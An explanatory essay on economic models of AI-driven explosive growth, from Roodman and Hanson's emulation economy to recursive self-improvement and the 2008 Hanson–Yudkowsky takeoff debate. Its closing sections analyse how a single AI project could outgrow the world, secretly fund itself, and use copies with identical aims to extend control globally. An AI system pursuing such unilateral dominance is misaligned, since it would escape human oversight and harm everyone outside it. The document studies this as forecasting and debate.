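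That result assumes that more output still leads to more people. If population instead grows independently of output, Roodman's condition for instability requires a φ above about −1.6. A φ of −3 is below that threshold, so the economy settles into steady growth. On these illustrative numbers, the fall in birth rates could by itself explain why acceleration stopped. If machines could do the work people do now, more output could again expand the supply of labor, and the threshold would return to about −9. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion.

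### What each model expects next

| Model | Growth in 2025 (recorded: 3.5%) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's fitted curve | over 8% | Infinite output in 2047, give or take 16 years |
| Hyperbola starting from 3% growth today | 3% | 4.5% by the mid-2040s, 9% by the mid-2060s, infinity in the late 2080s |
| Hanson's growth modes | 4.7% or 5.8% | No change for an unknown time, then perhaps a doubling every two weeks or less |
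| One industrial step, now complete | about 3% | Growth stays steady or drifts down to 2.5% or less by 2100 |

Roodman does not take the model's prediction of infinite output literally. Innovations take time to spread, which is enough to prevent it, and output also depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources and the explosion turns into a collapse. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse. Christiano likewise concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from history, but he still considered that a big change from assuming that the future will look like the recent past.

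In practice, the two accelerating models may differ less than the debate about them suggests. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky concluded that replacing the hyperbola with growth modes would weaken his case somewhat but still leave a good chance of explosive growth this century. Garfinkel's preferred reading also allows for another speed-up. He wrote that if growth has jumped twice, a forecaster who knows only that should put the odds of another jump above one half. Roodman, however, gave significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

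The historical data are too thin to decide between growth modes and hyperbolic acceleration. The ancient figures cannot show whether growth accelerated before 1500, and the reliable data contain only one speed-up and one slowdown. These could be a transition between modes followed by the normal pace of industrial growth. The slowdown could also be a pause in hyperbolic growth, since earlier pauses ended. But it has lasted about sixty years, or roughly three doublings of world product, which is long for a model that predicts acceleration within a few doublings.

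Future growth could count against the hyperbolic model but not against Hanson's. On a hyperbola with B at 0.55, the economy would be growing by about 9% a year two decades before the singularity, and governments would see growth rise for a generation. Hanson expected about three years between the first clear sign and annual doubling. If growth is still 3% in 2050, the hyperbola will have failed as a forecast, but Hanson's next mode could still be three years away.

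## An economy of copied minds that doubles in weeks

A curve fitted to past output does not explain what would cause the next speed-up. Hanson looked for a cause in the ordinary economics of saving and investment. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) found it hard to see how any single new technology could make the world economy grow very fast. A few months later, he identified machines that do human work as a possible cause.

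### Why one invention is rarely enough

An economy grows by using part of its output to build more capital, which, broadly defined, includes factories, software and a musician's skill. People save only if the return rewards them for waiting. Hanson reckoned that savers with typical preferences ask for about 3% a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the return is 5%.

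Many projects look far more profitable than that, but hardly anyone owns the exclusive right to a project in advance. The companies that hoped to build the dominant operating system for personal computers competed by starting earlier and spending more, until the expected return was close to the market rate. A technology that improves projects which are already good may therefore only make companies start the race sooner. To speed up growth, a technology must raise the return on the worst project that anyone still funds, which means improving almost every kind of capital.

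Bottlenecks make this difficult. Production needs land, materials, energy, specialists and regulatory approval, and a huge improvement in one of them improves the final product only a little. Most of the price of electricity goes to transporting it, so nearly free generation would at first have little effect. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson applied the same reasoning to radical nanotechnology. Manufacturing makes up less than a tenth of American output, so making it free would save the economy at most a tenth of its costs, or about three years of ordinary growth.

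He did find one way growth could speed up gradually. He estimates that savers reinvested 13% of their returns in new capital in 1750 and 68% in 1995. If the trend continues, the share will reach 100% around 2150, when the world's wealth, rather than people's impatience, would limit investment. The estimate for 1750 uses data from only two countries.

### Machines that flood a plateau

Human labour is an exception to the argument about single sectors, because nearly all production uses it. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and Hanson counted much of the rest as an indirect cost of labour.

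Hanson pictured tasks as a landscape, with tasks higher up where people have a greater advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground, and an ocean covers the tasks that machines do best. As machines get better or cheaper, the water rises. Workers whose tasks are flooded lose their jobs to machines, but the tasks still above water become more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, saddle makers and stable hands lost income while machinists and car designers gained. Hanson thought that such gains had outweighed the losses up to 2008.

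That could change if the water reached a wide plateau, a large group of tasks at which people have about the same advantage over machines. A small further improvement in machines would then let them take over all of those tasks. Hanson expected whole brain emulations to do this. An emulation would have roughly the strengths and weaknesses of the person whose brain it copied, so once emulations were cheap enough for one job, they would be cheap enough for most.

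Emulations would also be easy to copy. Building the first might cost many billions of dollars, but a copy might cost millions and the millionth copy thousands or less. Instead of educating each worker for years, an employer could train a few intensively and copy the best.

Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate. Factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise people, which he thought could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. Workers would get cheaper at the pace of computing, which has long improved faster than the economy has grown. And most improvements to a technology come from the people who build and use it, so wider use of computers would make them improve faster.

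An economy that doubles every 15 years would still take about four years to double if it grew four times as fast. Doubling in weeks therefore depends on falling costs and faster innovation.

### From the price of a worker to a doubling time

A simple calculation shows how a workforce that pays for its own expansion can grow so fast. If the owners of machine workers reinvest part of what the machines earn in building more of them, then

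growth rate = share reinvested × yearly earnings per machine / cost per machine

and the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by that rate. Suppose a machine worker costs $10,000 and earns $100,000 a year after running costs. If its owner reinvests everything, the stock of workers grows at a rate of 10, or 1,000% a year, and doubles in under four weeks. If the owner reinvests 20%, the rate is 2 and doubling takes about 18 weeks.

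This assumes that each new worker starts work as soon as its owner pays for it. A delay between payment and the first day of work slows growth as follows.

| Delay | Doubling time, everything reinvested | Doubling time, 20% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 weeks | 18 weeks |
| One month | 6 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Three months | 9 weeks | 26 weeks |
| One year | 21 weeks | 42 weeks |

A one-year wait for factories, chips or power connections is enough to lengthen the doubling time from weeks to months. The delay matters less at the lower savings rate, because the economy is already growing more slowly.

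How much owners would reinvest is uncertain. Rich countries have historically saved about a fifth of their income, but the savers in Hanson's June 1998 paper would reinvest far more. They require a return of 3% plus the growth rate of their consumption. At a return of 1,000%, they would therefore accept consumption growth of 997% and, if they kept the full return on each investment, reinvest nearly all of it.

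The more serious problem is that the earnings would fall. A million extra workers need tools, buildings and materials, and without them each worker adds less than the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, allowed for this by letting the economy invest in both workers and other capital, with no technological progress at all:

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

Here Y is output, A is the fixed level of technology, L is the number of workers, human or digital, and K is other capital. Using American data, they calculated that growth exceeds 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output saved. They estimated the actual cost at about $15,000 per worker, based on 2023 computing prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, the economy needs to save about 20% of its output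 to grow that fast, which is within the normal range.

By the same formula, the $10,000 worker with 20% saved gives growth of roughly 40% a year, so output doubles in a little under two years instead of 18 weeks. The difference comes from capital other than the workers themselves, of which the American economy has about $420,000 per worker. In this model, if workers could be bought for $10,000, each would have only about $4,300 of equipment and would produce about a quarter as much as a worker does today. Even if the economy reinvested all its output, it would take about four months to double.

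So cheap copies of human workers could by themselves produce growth faster than any country has seen, but not a doubling every few weeks.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson's own model includes technological progress. He announced it on 30 September 1998 in a mailing-list message, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998). The paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds machine workers to the standard economic model of long-run growth.

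Each input in the model has a weight, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. If growth is steady, its rate is

G = (T + w·H + m·C) / (1 − k − m)

- T is the growth of general technology, which Hanson set at 1% a year.
- H is the growth of the human population, 1.5%, and w is the weight of human labour, 0.25.
- C is the rate at which computers get cheaper. A price that halves every two years gives about 35%.
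- m is the weight of computers, 0.02, and k is the weight of all other capital, 0.5, which includes education.

While computers only assist people, G = (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and world product doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace people at every job, the weight of human labour moves to computers, so w falls to 0 and m rises to 0.27. Then G = (1 + 9.36) / 0.23, or 45% a year. The numerator rises fivefold because most of the labour input now gets cheaper at the pace of computing. The denominator halves because the economy can now invest in more workers, whose output pays for still more.

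Secondary accounts give different figures for this result. Erdil and Besiroglu say growth after machine intelligence would be on the order of the improvement in computing, which they put at 40% a year. That 40% is the yearly gain in computing per dollar, while the model's growth rate is 45%. The 45% rate compounds continuously, so output rises by 57% over a year and doubles in about 18 months.

| Case | Doubling time of world product |
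|---|---|
| Computers only assist people | 16 years |
| Machines can do all human work | 18 months |
| Machines do most work, but people keep a fifth of labour's weight | 27 months |
| Machines can do all work, input weights 20% higher | under 6 months |
| Same, input weights 28% higher | about 1 month |
| Same, input weights 30% higher | no steady rate |

Hanson published the first four rows, and the other two continue his calculation. The weights matter so much because the denominator approaches zero as k + m approaches 1. At a total of 1, doubling all the capital and machine workers would double output, and the technology gains would then make growth accelerate without limit. Hanson deliberately chose a cautious 0.77 and noted that growth theorists often assume 1 or more. But he ignored depreciation and the time it takes to build things.

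The model therefore supports the claim that growth could become ten times faster. It yields a doubling every month only if the weights fall within a narrow range, and nobody can measure them precisely enough to tell whether they do. The forecast that the economy would double in weeks rests mainly on Hanson's extrapolation from past growth modes.

A variant of the model, in which technology improves as the world's cumulative output grows, is even more sensitive. Hanson set the strength of this effect to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth is no longer steady but explosive. If this variant were right, a fall of one percentage point in labour's weight would have made the 1998 economy grow explosively. Computers have since taken on much more work while growth has stayed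 ordinary, so the variant is probably wrong. Hanson treated it as an example of how dramatic such models can be and kept to the cautious version.

He also used the history of growth to defend his numbers. He wrote that projecting the historical trend gave a median forecast that the economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025, but world growth in 2025 was 3.5%.

### How the change would arrive

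In the simplest version of the model, machines become able to do all human jobs at the same time. Hanson also worked out a version in which people's advantage over machines varies by job, and machines take over jobs one after another as computers get cheaper.

The speed of the change depends on how much people's advantage over machines varies between jobs. Hanson supposed that it is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years, machines would then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years, while output per person grew by 22% a year. If the advantage varied by a factor of 100 instead, the transition would take much longer.

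Output per person would more than double in those four years, but the same equations imply that human wages would fall by about a quarter. Before the transition, wages rise with output per person. Afterwards, a person earns no more than a machine that can do the same job, so wages fall almost as fast as the price of computers, halving about every two years.

In Hanson's main case, the number of machine workers would double in about ten months, while output would take 18. Output per worker would therefore fall, as it did in farming societies where population grew faster than the food supply. Wages would settle at the cost of keeping a machine running, which Hanson described in IEEE Spectrum as the rent on a tiny body, a few watts of power, spare parts and a network connection.

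People could still become richer if they owned a constant fraction of all capital. *What the Future Holds*, a Bet On It post by Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, quotes Hanson's view that the "tiny fraction of future humans who are not robots" might keep a high average living standard while most of humanity's descendants live near subsistence. Caplan takes this to mean that people would keep consuming well above subsistence, while the machines would vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to subsist.

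The average does not reflect people who own nothing, since someone who has only wages would lose almost all income. Hanson remarked that a small part of the wealth could support everyone comfortably, but that does not mean its owners would share it. He thought some human jobs might survive because rich customers want real people to serve and entertain them, and that wages in those jobs could rise. His 27-month case includes a lasting share of such work.

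Hanson considered several legal positions for the machines, including slavery, freedom with the risk of eviction, and freedom with debts that a creditor could collect by repossession. He doubted that governments could ban cheap machine workers, because the profits would create a black market unless enforcement was worldwide and draconian. Investors would choose the few people whose copies worked best under hard conditions, so the population might consist of trillions of copies of a few very docile minds.

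Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) expands these ideas, using standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences to describe a society of emulations, or "ems". Its economy doubles every month or so. Most ems are copies of a few hundred highly productive people, and a typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. Most ems live and work in virtual reality, and their hardware fills a few dense, hot cities. Humans live outside these cities and get most of their income from investments.

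An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience 83 years each month. If the economy doubled monthly, it would seem to that em to grow by less than 1% a year, more slowly than ours does. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but that would be one or two thousand years for such ems.

### Automation without emulation

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI has advanced instead by training large networks on data. Later growth models cover any kind of AI that can replace human labour, and their claims are milder than a doubling in weeks. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in a little over two and a half years.

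Like Roodman, Davidson thought that AI could restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates had broken. He found that many models built to explain today's steady growth also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. He concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain. He thought stagnation was plausible too, because research gets harder while the number of researchers may stop rising.

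Most economists at the time expected neither. In the survey Davidson examined, every expert gave a 90% chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey did not mention advanced AI, and respondents saw only growth data for the twentieth century.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the argument in a compact form. Suppose output is AK^β, where K now includes AI workers because investment can produce them. Technology A improves with research spending, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Growth accelerates without limit if

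r + β > 1

where r is the long-run percentage gain in technology from a 1% increase in research spending. They took r to be about 0.32 from a study of American productivity. The condition then holds for any β above 0.68.

Meeting this threshold depends less on exact parameter values than it does in Hanson's variant. Copying every factory and worker should double output, which would make β equal to 1, and fixed inputs such as land would need a weight of almost a third to lower it to 0.68. Even Hanson's cautious total of 0.77 is high enough, since 0.77 + 0.32 is 1.09, which is above 1. The weak point is r, which is estimated from human researchers in an economy growing at about 2% per person. Erdil and Besiroglu warned that predictions of explosive growth apply economic models outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

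They reviewed nine objections and found none decisive, often because critics had not worked out how much growth an obstacle would still allow. They took regulation more seriously but thought it would have to be worldwide and lasting to hold growth down, much as Hanson had argued about bans on machine workers. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They reported that Davidson had given 30%, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

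According to Erdil and Besiroglu, an earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's 2023 survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, covered models of this kind with predictions ranging from a moderate acceleration in growth to infinite output in finite time.

### Tasks that only people can do

Economists who expect modest effects disagree with these models mainly about what happens when a few tasks resist automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, uses a model to show that growth can stay limited even after machines do almost everything, if tasks are essential and poor substitutes for one another. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever is still expensive. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why live music and nursing keep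 getting more expensive.

Hanson's model allows for jobs that only humans can do, but it assumes that the share of spending on them stays constant. Abundant machine work can then make up for scarce human work, so these jobs slow growth without stopping it. Reserving a fifth of labour's weight for people therefore lengthens the doubling time only from 18 to 27 months.

The result is different if tasks substitute poorly for one another. The CES formula that Hanson used to join farming to industry can represent this with a power of −1. If people do a share h of the tasks and machines increase the output of the rest X-fold, total output rises to

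Y = 1 / ((1 − h)/X + h)

times its original level. However large X becomes, Y cannot exceed 1/h. If people keep 20% of tasks, output can grow at most fivefold. If they keep 5%, it can grow twentyfold, which is between four and five doublings.

So a few tasks that are hard to automate limit output, but output can grow a lot before reaching that limit. An economy that took ten years to grow twentyfold would average 35% growth a year, which counts as explosive by Davidson's definition. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise argued that rapid automation could bring explosive growth, even if only temporarily. The limit also rises if the share h keeps falling. The dispute then depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, which growth theory cannot determine.

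In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus worked out what official statistics should show if computers were about to take over production. Capital, especially computers and software, should receive a rising share of income, and productivity growth should pick up. He concluded from the data then available that such a change was not near.

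How much warning these tests would give depends on how much jobs vary in their suitability for machines. In Hanson's version with varied jobs, labour's share of income falls as machines take over, so the statistics would show the change while it was happening. But if machines went from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years, a government that receives good data a year late would have little time to respond. In his simplest version, labour's share would not move until the day machines became cheaper than people. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence against a slow transition already under way in 2015, but weak evidence against a sudden one later.

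### Two feedback loops

AI companies now use AI to speed up their own research, so researchers have recently modelled what happens when machines take over research before the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

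Two feedback loops could make growth explosive. In the technological loop, better technology speeds up further research, as when better software designs better software or helps to design chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Each improvement tends to take more research than the last, so growth becomes explosive only if the two loops together outweigh these diminishing returns.

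As a made-up example, suppose each doubling of research effort improves software enough to provide another 0.7 of a doubling through the technological loop alone. The next round provides 0.49, then 0.34, and the process fades after adding about 2.3 doublings. If the economic loop adds another 0.4 of a doubling in each round, every round is 1.1 times as large as the one before, and growth accelerates without limit, which neither loop could cause by itself.

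Growth can be enormous even if each doubling of research effort directly produces slightly less than one further doubling. At 0.9 further doublings per round, one initial doubling leads to nine more in total, a 512-fold increase. At 0.95 it leads to 19 more, a 500,000-fold increase. In practice, the outcome depends on roughly how large this number is and how long each round takes, more than on whether it is just above or just below 1. The objection that a tiny change in a parameter decides the result is stronger against models such as Hanson's learning variant, which goes from ordinary growth to runaway growth when a single weight moves from 0.25 to 0.24.

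Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to infinite output within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not change this result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Whether machines would do so is the same empirical question that divides them from the sceptics.

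Another doubt is how much extra researchers would speed progress. Most models assume that doubling the research workforce always speeds progress by the same proportion, whether it goes from a thousand people to two thousand or from a billion AI systems to two billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges this, because extra researchers help only as long as they can divide the work into useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results. It still concludes that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. The same limit applies to Hanson's expectation that computers would improve faster when more people and machines worked on them.

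Nobody has yet measured whether the combined loops are strong enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) leaves for future work an estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included, as well as the return to research when growth is not steady and the role of research taste, meaning the judgment about which problems are worth pursuing.

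A company can sell better software to fund research, but the economic loop becomes strong only when many other firms use the software to produce more, as in the trading economy Hanson described. Much of the technological loop, however, could run inside one company that uses its own AI systems to design its software and publishes none of it.

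## A single system that outgrows the world: the 2008 dispute

Hanson opened his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists who had received a business plan from a company called UberTool. UberTool makes tools that improve other tools. It plans to sell little and keep its technology to itself, using each better tool to improve the rest, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He wrote that groups of tools often improve one another for a while, but that such bursts usually end quickly and that at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

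Hanson's real-life example was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved him, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

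Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outrun the world, but he attributed this to weak feedback. If a firm creates only 1% of the technical progress it uses and takes the rest from outside, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart's tools also helped people type and edit, while the hard creative work went on in parts of the brain that no tool could reach. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If the compiler makes its own code 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more improvements, the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

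He had a better example in EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It could change its own rules of thumb and the rules it used to change them. It won a championship in the war game Traveller, then stopped finding improvements. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the kind of abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson preferred Lenat's own explanation, that the program knew too little, which had led Lenat to spend the following decades on Cyc, a project to hand-code a huge stock of everyday knowledge.

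So neither man thought that self-improvement alone was enough. They disagreed about an AI that could do all of its own research. Hanson's estimate here was under 1%, and he attributed an estimate of more than 10% to Yudkowsky. In his published reply, Yudkowsky did not dispute the 10% figure and corrected only the credit for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed long before him. Both estimates exclude brain emulations, which Hanson expected to arrive first, in roughly two to six decades. His low estimate may therefore partly reflect his view that hand-coded AI would come late.

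### Carrying a trend across a change in its causes

Hanson used what forecasters call the outside view, which predicts an event from the record of similar past events. Yudkowsky thought this worked well for some problems, such as estimating how long a project will take, because people usually underestimate the time and past projects are a better guide than a detailed plan. For other problems, exact calculation works without a record, and engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path from physics before anyone has flown one. But he argued that when something new changes the forces at work, forecasters have neither a suitable record nor an exact calculation. They can then only reason about causes, and should draw only loose conclusions where the evidence clearly favors one side.

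Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce that trend, and their neurons have run at the same speed throughout. He could not say what the new doubling time would be if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, but he would be "downright indignant" if progress did not speed up.

He expected self-improving AI to change the causes of progress more deeply than any invention had. Evolution has improved cats and brains have improved science, while evolution and the brain themselves have stayed almost the same. The rare exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution itself worked, started new eras of faster progress. He argued that an AI able to rewrite all of its own code could change every part of the process that designs it.

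Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of feedback with a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes it at constant speed covers the same distance every minute, but if its speed rose in proportion to the distance covered, the distance would grow exponentially. He argued that when an AI's progress similarly increases its ability to make progress, the result should be either almost nothing, if the AI is too weak to improve itself much, or an explosion. He thought steady, moderate growth would require the returns to self-improvement to fall within a narrow range.

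That is why he objected to Hanson's list of transitions. To put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the single word "singularity", he wrote, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there." Anyone who does so has already assumed that AI belongs on the list. The only event he would compare with self-improving AI was the appearance of the first self-replicating molecule, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the billions of years before it. He also thought that Hanson's forecast gave too little weight to what the next big innovation would be. He could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years if the innovation were a set of drugs that each added five IQ points, but if it were a superintelligence, he saw no reason for growth to stop at one doubling a month.

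Hanson replied with the example of a hammer. Its length and the mass of its head help determine how hard it hits, while its texture and colour help determine whether it would look good on a wall. Each description suits its purpose, and neither is deeper than the other. He claimed that growth economics offered the right description of machine minds because thousands of researchers had tested its concepts on other systems that grow by accumulating knowledge. Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts himself, and few others had used them.

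Hanson also pointed out that his growth forecast was unconditional. Someone who does not know whether drugs or superintelligence will come first can still give one range covering both and revise it later. Hanson gave a break in his series a chance of a quarter to a half, so it would be only "one or two bits of surprise" to him. This modest claim for the outside view leaves plenty of room for Yudkowsky's scenario, so Hanson's figure of under 1% must rest mainly on his separate evidence about how innovations spread.

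He then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. As he understood it, the theory implied that growth should have jumped most when evolution and human culture began, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two fitted this pattern. Farming and industry had raised growth by about as much as the arrival of humans. Writing was an unlikely cause of farming, since few people could write and their writing did little to help farmers.

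Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates. If wolves that hunt better but need more food replace the others, the population falls even though the design has improved. He also thought that changes to the designing process are so rare that ordinary inventions explain most of the record. The wolf example is a good reason not to measure design quality by population, but it also leaves his theory with few claims that could be tested against history. When Hanson asked what data supported the theory, Yudkowsky said that he needed it only for easy questions. One of his examples was whether the returns fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff, which was the question in dispute and not an easy one.

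### Why some leads were total and others small

The first to make an advance has sometimes gained a total lead. All known life descends from one origin, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. The first farmers and industrialists gained much less over their neighbours. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to leakage, the spread of a leader's innovations to rivals. Useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy a better brain, and the improvement spread only as humans multiplied. People can copy each other's ploughs and machines by watching, talking and trading.

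Leakage was one of fifteen factors Hanson listed as separating winners from losers. Leads grow when competitors start with very different resources, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. They shrink when rivals depend on one another for inputs. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focused mostly on this factor, while Hanson asked what barrier would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching the others.

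Yudkowsky replied that AIs might well share improvements with each other, though he thought it unlikely, but that humans still could not use them, because a better algorithm for the cortex does not help someone whose cortex is made of neurons. He had made the point in a dialogue about early humans, in which a sceptic argues that chimpanzees, with 95% of the same genes, should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The other speaker answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could give in return would justify. This argument is a serious reason to worry about people who live by their work. But it implies that many AIs would leave humanity behind together, not that one system would outgrow all the others.

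Hanson's post *Emulations Go Foom*, of 22 November 2008, described how a race to emulate a brain might go. While a project with a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, nobody who controlled that much money would believe in it. Once the cost fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. When one produced a sane, talking emulation, even a very expensive one, the news would attract enormous investment. Hanson expected the leader to be hardly more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so rivals would not have to start from scratch.

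The leader would then have to make its emulation cheaper than a human worker. Hanson expected some large savings at first and then a long series of small ones. Selling would take months or years because of regulators, marketing and the need to reorganise workplaces. Different teams might therefore be the first to emulate a brain, the first to sell emulations and the first to make them very cheap. Each step gives rivals a chance to catch up. However, the one-year lead is Hanson's judgement and is not based on a calculation.

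### What a year's lead would be worth

These figures are illustrative, not estimates by either side. Suppose an AI system produces $1 billion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion, and its output alone starts to double every week. To match the rest of the world, its output must grow 100,000-fold, which takes about 16.6 doublings (log₂ 100,000).

| Week | Yearly output of the system | Compared with the rest of the world |
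|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.001% |
| 10 | $1 trillion | 1% |
| 13 | $8 trillion | 8% |
| 15 | $33 trillion | 33% |
| 17 | $131 trillion | 131% |

The system would match the world in about 17 weeks, and for the first ten it would be too small to show up clearly in world statistics. Starting size makes little difference, because a system starting at $1 million a year would need only ten more weeks.

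Now suppose that rivals start from the same size and grow at the same rate, but later. The leader's output divided by that of any one rival is then

2^(lead time / doubling time)

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.4% ahead | 1.2% ahead | 5% ahead |
| 1 year | 6% ahead | 19% ahead | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
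| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | about 4,000 times |

Hanson forecast both a lead of up to a year and an economy that might double every month. Together these are a problem for him, because a one-year lead would span twelve doublings. His comparison with the rise of industry helps less than he thought, since Britain's 40-year lead over Germany was worth little more than one doubling. In an economy that doubled monthly, an equivalent lead would last about five weeks, so rivals would have to copy about 400 times as fast as Germany did to keep the lead that short.

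Hanson has three possible replies. Two draw on his own posts, and the third draws on his side's account of capital markets.

The leader would have its one-year lead while emulations are still expensive and the economy is growing at its old rate. If growth speeds up only after several teams have cheap emulations, the leader has few economic doublings to itself. Rivals might also copy faster, because emulations that think a thousand times as fast as people could study a product a thousand times as fast. Chip factories and regulators would not speed up as much.

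A rival that starts late can catch up by starting larger. James Miller, an economist who wrote a guest post, pointed out that a firm with good long-run prospects could raise all the money it needed on capital markets. With monthly doubling, a rival that starts a year late would need about 4,000 times as much to draw level, or $4 trillion instead of $1 billion, which is out of reach for nearly everyone. But one that starts a month late would need only twice as much.

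The most important reply, which is on Hanson's list, is that when firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too. A system that doubles every week must also double its chips, power stations and buildings every week. In the last week before it matched the world, it would have to add capacity worth half of today's world economy. If it buys that capacity, its suppliers must grow almost as fast as it does, so the whole economy speeds up.

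This argument is stronger as a limit on how quickly one system can grow by itself than as a limit on how much the system ends up owning. Suppliers can earn well while the owner of the scarce technology takes most of the profit, and Britain dominated many of the customers it depended on. The argument also fails if the system can make its own inputs or grow a long way on existing hardware.

### Shulman's army of copies

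Carl Shulman argued that existing hardware might be enough, and he built his case on Hanson's own technology. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he described the moment when a project's emulated engineers become cheaper than human ones. The project no longer has to recruit and train people, since it can copy its best engineers as often as it has computers to run them. He wrote the rate of progress as

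ds/dt = h · e(s)

Here s is the amount of research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the quantity of computing hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. More research makes the software more efficient, so e rises with s, and more researchers then work on the next improvement.

Shulman argued that steady doubling requires e to rise in a very particular way, and that ten times the hardware would turn it into an explosion. In the equation, though, how e depends on s determines whether growth fades, stays exponential or accelerates without limit, while hardware sets the pace. With ten times the hardware, the same progress takes a tenth of the time, whatever the shape of the curve. The time saved could still be dramatic. If work divided perfectly among researchers, a million copies could match a decade of progress by a thousand engineers in less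 than four days. Research does not divide that well, so the actual speedup would be smaller.

A government could supply the hardware by handing over a large part of the country's server farms. Shulman thought a government that understood the stakes would nationalise any private project. If it somehow did not, the project could earn money by secretly selling music, games and books made by its emulations.

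Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". Making money from emulations does not by itself help anyone make better ones, and every rival with money can invest in research too. When Yudkowsky said that the leader would get its researchers at wholesale prices, Hanson answered that the leader cannot rent out an emulation while using it for research, so the emulation's true cost is the lost rent. If buying from oneself were an advantage, conglomerates would beat specialised firms, but they usually do worse.

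That reply is sound when there is a market for the emulations. But Hanson himself expected regulators and customers to delay that market by months or years, and during the delay the leader would give up little by using every copy for research. Shulman added that a secret design earns far more than one that rivals can steal once the product is on sale. For both reasons, the first project would be more likely to build up its lead before selling anything.

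Shulman's other argument was about loyalty. The staff of a company of thousands have different aims, and they quarrel, leave and take secrets with them. A million copies of a few carefully chosen people would begin with identical aims, and the project running them could replace any copy that drifted with an earlier saved version. He thought a state that did this might secure itself against revolt, improve its emulations at great speed and then extend its control over the rest of the world. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideological movements split, so copies would make poor cartels. He also thought profit-seeking projects would choose people for sanity and skills rather than fanatical loyalty.

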